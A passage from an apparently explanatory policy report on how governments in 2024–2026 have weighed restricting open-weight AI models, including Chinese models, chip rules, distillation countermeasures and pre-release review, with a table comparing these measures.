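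How much one developer can add to the delay depends on what the others publish. If Moonshot withholds a model and Zhipu publishes an equally capable one a week later, Moonshot has added a week. The length of the delay depends on the most capable developer willing to publish, so each developer can truthfully say that its own restraint would change little.

### What governments have decided so far

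In July 2024, a week after Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Department of Commerce, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It used marginal risk as its standard and found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and be ready to act.

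Two years later, officials describe the risks more concretely but still do not call for a ban. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, acknowledges that open-weight models benefit research and people with few resources, but warns that nobody can recall these models and that their safeguards are easier to remove. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well behind the strongest closed American models. AISI recommends combining several partial safeguards and acknowledges that none guarantees safety.

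In 2026, the White House set up a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models. The Next Web reports that the framework so far does not cover open models, although their developers have the fewest options after release.

Most of the debate in Washington is about Chinese models and mixes several worries, including copying, dependence and security. Mozilla writes that policymakers debated a ban over the summer and decided against it. Another proposal was to add Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would require American companies to get a licence before exporting technology to them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had not done so by mid-October. Zhou describes a narrower response that includes bans on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical measures against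 distillation. For example, Anthropic now prevents users from editing a conversation's history in ways that help them extract the model's reasoning.

### Restrictions and files already copied

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Effect on copies already downloaded | Effect on later models |
|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on using Chinese models | Debated and declined | Companies that obey the law would stop using them | Fewer American users |
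| Entity List | No listing by mid-October | None | Developers would lose American technology and contracts |
| Bans on government purchases | Part of the US response | Public bodies stop using them | Small |
| Measures against distillation | Anthropic introduced some in October | None | Less training text from closed models |
| Limits on rented chips | New rule in November | None | Slower training |
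| Review before release | Voluntary, reportedly for closed models only | None | Could delay or stop a release |

Most of these measures can only affect future models. Meta's takedown notices failed to remove the first LLaMA weights from the internet in 2023, when far fewer people wanted them. A ban would also be hard to apply to derivatives with new names, such as Cursor's Composer 2.

Larger models are somewhat easier to restrict, because most people can use one as large as Kimi K3 only through a hosting company. If governments made hosts remove it or check their customers, many casual users would lose access. An attacker with money could still rent GPUs and load the files, and the owner of the machines would not normally see what the attacker was running. A model the size of Qwen3.6-27B, once compressed, runs on a single gaming card, so people can use it without a host. Since attackers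 already get good results from small and old models, restrictions on hosting would have the least effect on the models they actually use.

A ban on using Chinese open models would mainly affect ordinary American companies. By Raschka's measure, the best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so these companies would lose roughly that much in general ability. The ban might still make sense to someone worried about dependence on China or hidden behaviour in Chinese models. It would be a weak defence against hacking, because attackers could keep using the models.

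Measures aimed at training have better prospects but work slowly. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that the government is restricting Chinese developers' access to chips while American competitors block them from collecting model outputs. In November, the Commerce Department's BIS (2026) announced a chip rule that covers rented computing power abroad. If these measures work, they could lengthen the lag and give defenders more time. They would hold back both harmless and dangerous abilities, and they don't apply to American developers such as Amazon and Meta, which now publish large models too.

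A required review before release could stop dangerous models and let the rest through. It would have to cover every country with a capable developer. An American law could bind Amazon and Meta, but Moonshot and Zhipu publish from China, where only the Chinese government could require them to wait for a review.
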